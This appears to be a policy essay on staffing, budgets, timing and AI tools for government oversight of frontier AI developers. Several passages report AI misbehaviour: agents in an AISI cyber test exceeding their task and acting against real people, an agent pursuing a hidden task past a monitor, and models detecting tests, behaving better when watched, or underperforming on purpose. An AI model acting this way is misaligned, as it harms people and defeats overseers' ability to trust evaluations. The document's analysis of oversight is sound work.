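The American testing centre, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is much smaller than Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| | CAISSI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million or $15 million, depending on the source | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30 |
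| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 100 technical staff |
| Recent work | Has stopped publishing its model assessments | Has tested more than 30 advanced models |

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the lower American figure, about an eighth of the British budget, and IFP gives the higher one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the staff comparison and puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, which fits IFP's figure better. The British figures come from the science department, DSIT, whose annual report also gives the numbers of staff and models. The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers that neither testing centre has, but a power to demand information is of little use without people who can interpret the answers.

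CAISSI has problems besides money. According to ABC News, the government fired one director within days of hiring him in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now filling in. Officials at the centre were also recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings. At the end of September, the team that assesses frontier models was not hiring, according to the centre's careers page at NIST (2026). In June, a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress would still have to pass the bill and then provide the money.

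METR's assessment of Anthropic gives a rough idea of how many people continuous oversight would need. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, although EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) counts six people with access to the company's offices and tools. Suppose an agency wanted to maintain that level of effort all year:

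1. Following one question at five developers would take 12.5 people, and at six developers 15.
2. An agency would have more than one question. If it also followed dangerous capabilities, the monitoring of research agents, and the security and use of computing power, it would need four times as many, or 50 to 60 people.
3. Adding a quarter for managers, lawyers and absences brings the total to between 63 and 75.

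This estimate is crude. The questions overlap, which would save some work, but other developers might cooperate less than Anthropic did. The number is still manageable. AISI already has more technical staff than this, although they do research as well as test models.

Pay may be a bigger obstacle than headcount. Most of AISI's job offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. At the top of that range, 60 technical staff would cost £8.7 million a year before pensions. Thomas assumes that good AI engineers cost $1 million each, which would bring the total to $60 million, at least four times CAISSI's whole budget. That is still a small sum for a national government. The United States could afford to watch every frontier developer closely but has so far chosen not to.

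An agency with 75 staff could watch more companies at once, but each assessment might still take as long as the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic. By METR's estimate, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, so those eleven weeks contained about 21 weeks of progress at the earlier pace.

### What AI already does for evaluators

Evaluators have begun to use AI in their own work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used its free access to Claude at Anthropic mostly to analyse data. METR has also had to look for a replacement for its slow method of measuring how much AI helps programmers, which randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the results are no longer reliable, because some programmers refuse to take part or hold back the tasks on which they expect AI to help most. Many also run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task is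 less informative. One alternative METR has explored is partly automatic analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

AI can also monitor other AI. In one METR experiment, an agent tried to carry out a hidden task alongside its assigned one, while a second model reviewed its actions and tried to catch it. The second model's accuracy depended on its strength relative to the agent. This matters for oversight because a developer's best internal model may be stronger than any model an outside evaluator can use to monitor it.

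AISI uses an AI monitor to search the records of its tests for cheating. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then compared its results with cases people had found by hand. AISI treats the monitor's count as a minimum because the monitor may miss cases. This is a sensible way to use AI in an audit, since a person can read a small sample closely and estimate how far to trust the AI on the rest.

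The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, has started a project with European central banks to simulate markets with AI agents, according to Advisor Perspectives. Officials can run the agents through any number of simulated markets to look for problems before real traders cause them. Some early research suggests that AI traders could collude in ways that are hard to detect, while other research suggests they might trade more rationally than people and make bubbles less likely.

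A simulation could reveal a badly designed circuit breaker, like the one China introduced in January 2016, before it took effect. Overseers of AI could similarly test a waiting period on simulated developers that try to get around it. But the simulated agents would have to resemble the real ones, and the central banks' project is better evidence that officials see promise in the method than that the method works.

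Former CFTC commissioner Kristin Johnson has raised the idea of regulators using AI systems to supervise firms directly. According to Norm Ai's account of a 2025 forum, she said that regulators already use AI to spot unusual trading, and that she expects oversight to remain backward-looking without new approaches. Spotting an unusual trade is a much smaller step than deciding what to do about it.

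### Which work gets faster

More computing power speeds up some of an overseer's tasks a great deal and others hardly at all.

| Task | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Searching logs of agents' actions | Reading all of them, on many machines at once | Checking the suspicious cases |
| Testing a model's abilities | Running and scoring tests with clear answers | Designing harder tests and judging open-ended work |
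| Checking how a developer uses its computing power | Comparing its reports with its records | Getting access, and settling what counts as safety research |
| Blocking a model | Summarising the evidence | Hearing the developer's side and making the decision |
| Writing a rule | Drafting it and sorting public comments | The comment period and the vote |
| Punishing a violation | Searching documents | Interviews, hearings and appeals |

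Testing is harder to automate than it looks. For its review of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR gave the model two tasks: competing to train a small language model quickly, and doing open-ended research and writing a report on it. A computer can time the first, but assessing the quality of a research report depends much more on judgement. Tests also become too easy as models improve. METR originally estimated how long a task AI could handle with tasks that mostly took people eight hours or less. It added longer ones in January 2026, but models had nearly mastered those too by the time of its progress report. Replacing them means writing tasks that take days and finding skilled people to attempt them for comparison. Ten months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were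 becoming harder to measure.

Some delays occur because testing is dangerous. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests while several teams tightened internet access, set up live monitoring and reconsidered how they design tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. Faster computers would not have shortened the pause by much, because the institute was deciding what it could safely run.

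A simple calculation gives the limit. Suppose a review takes 100 days, of which half is analysis and half is interviews, meetings and decisions. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster:

50 ÷ 10 + 50 = 55 days

Making the analysis a hundred times faster would save only another four and a half days. However good the AI gets, the review takes at least 50 days until someone shortens the other half. More generally, if AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor of *s*, the review takes:

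100 × (1 − *f* + *f* ÷ *s*) days

A 55-day review is useful because it would fit within the 60-day wait that Amodei proposes, while a 100-day review would not. But it barely keeps up with the acceleration METR found. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, AI advances as much in 55 days as it used to in about 105, which is slightly more than it advanced during the original 100-day review, before AI sped up development or review. At three times the earlier pace, it advances as much in 55 days as it used to in 165.

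If AI development moves three times as fast, the review would have to take about 33 days to limit progress during it to what used to take 100 days. Faster analysis alone cannot shorten the review that much, but if the agency also cut the human half to 25 days, the whole review would take 30. It could do that by agreeing access in advance, interviewing staff while the analysis is still running, and giving one official authority to decide by a fixed date. These are ordinary administrative changes, and past a certain point they save more time than better AI.

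The same limit applies to developers. A reader of Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's productivity pointed out that if programmers spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double their output. A company can escape this limit by letting AI make more of the research decisions, but a government has less freedom to do so. When an official blocks a model, the developer is entitled to know who decided and why, and a court may ask the same questions. Fully automatic decisions make more sense for narrow matters that anyone can check, such as rejecting a safety report that lacks a required test.

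### Tools from the companies under review

An overseer that used AI for most of its analysis would probably rent the AI from a company it oversees. That company could raise the price, withdraw access or keep its best model for itself. The company might also learn what the overseer suspected from the questions it asked the model. In the worst case, the model could be less likely to report problems at the company that trained it, whether or not anyone intended this.

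Anthropic argues that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. METR's free use of Claude was a small dependence of this kind. Restrictions on models could also hinder oversight unintentionally. For instance, Fable 5's limits on help with frontier AI development might affect an auditor of AI research.

The SEC's experience suggests that such a dependence can last. Four years after MIDAS started, the SEC (2017) said it intended to give Tradeworx another contract without inviting competing bids. Another data company, MayStreet, later became a supplier, according to Markets Media's *MayStreet to Provide Data for MIDAS*. Tradeworx's tool sorted records that exchanges had produced, so a regulator that doubted the results could go back to the records. But an AI model's judgement that an agent behaved well is harder to check that way.

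Overseers can reduce the risk by having models from competing developers review the same evidence, and by running models with downloadable weights on their own machines. They can also own the software around the models. AISI's testing platform, Inspect, is open source, and in June AISI began releasing other parts of the software behind its tests. These steps don't fully solve the problem, because METR's experiment suggests that a weaker model will make a worse monitor. A law could require each developer to let the overseer use its strongest internal model from the day the developer's own researchers get it. The overseer would then have the same tool as the developer, and could check the results with a competitor's model.

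### Models that suspect a test

AI can run far more tests than people can, but the tests are informative only if a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. METR says that models typically detect when they are being tested, and behave better when they do. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), AISI warns that several properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening. Running more tests does not help with this, because if the model detects all of them, each one gives the overseer the same misleading result.

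This is a serious problem for tests of how a model chooses to behave. It matters less for tests of what a model can do, because a model that solves a hard problem has shown that it can, even if it suspects it is being tested. A model could still underperform on purpose, and METR has improved its automatic monitors to catch that.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need access to a model's internal workings because they can no longer reliably detect deception from its answers alone. METR is studying ways to detect when a model is reasoning about whether it is being tested. It is also considering highly realistic simulations, but doesn't know whether they are feasible.

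Overseers can also rely less on tests and more on records of agents' real work. Research agents at an AI developer leave logs of their actions, which AI can search quickly. As in tests, an agent might behave differently if it detects monitoring, but the logs would at least cover the behaviour that overseers care about.
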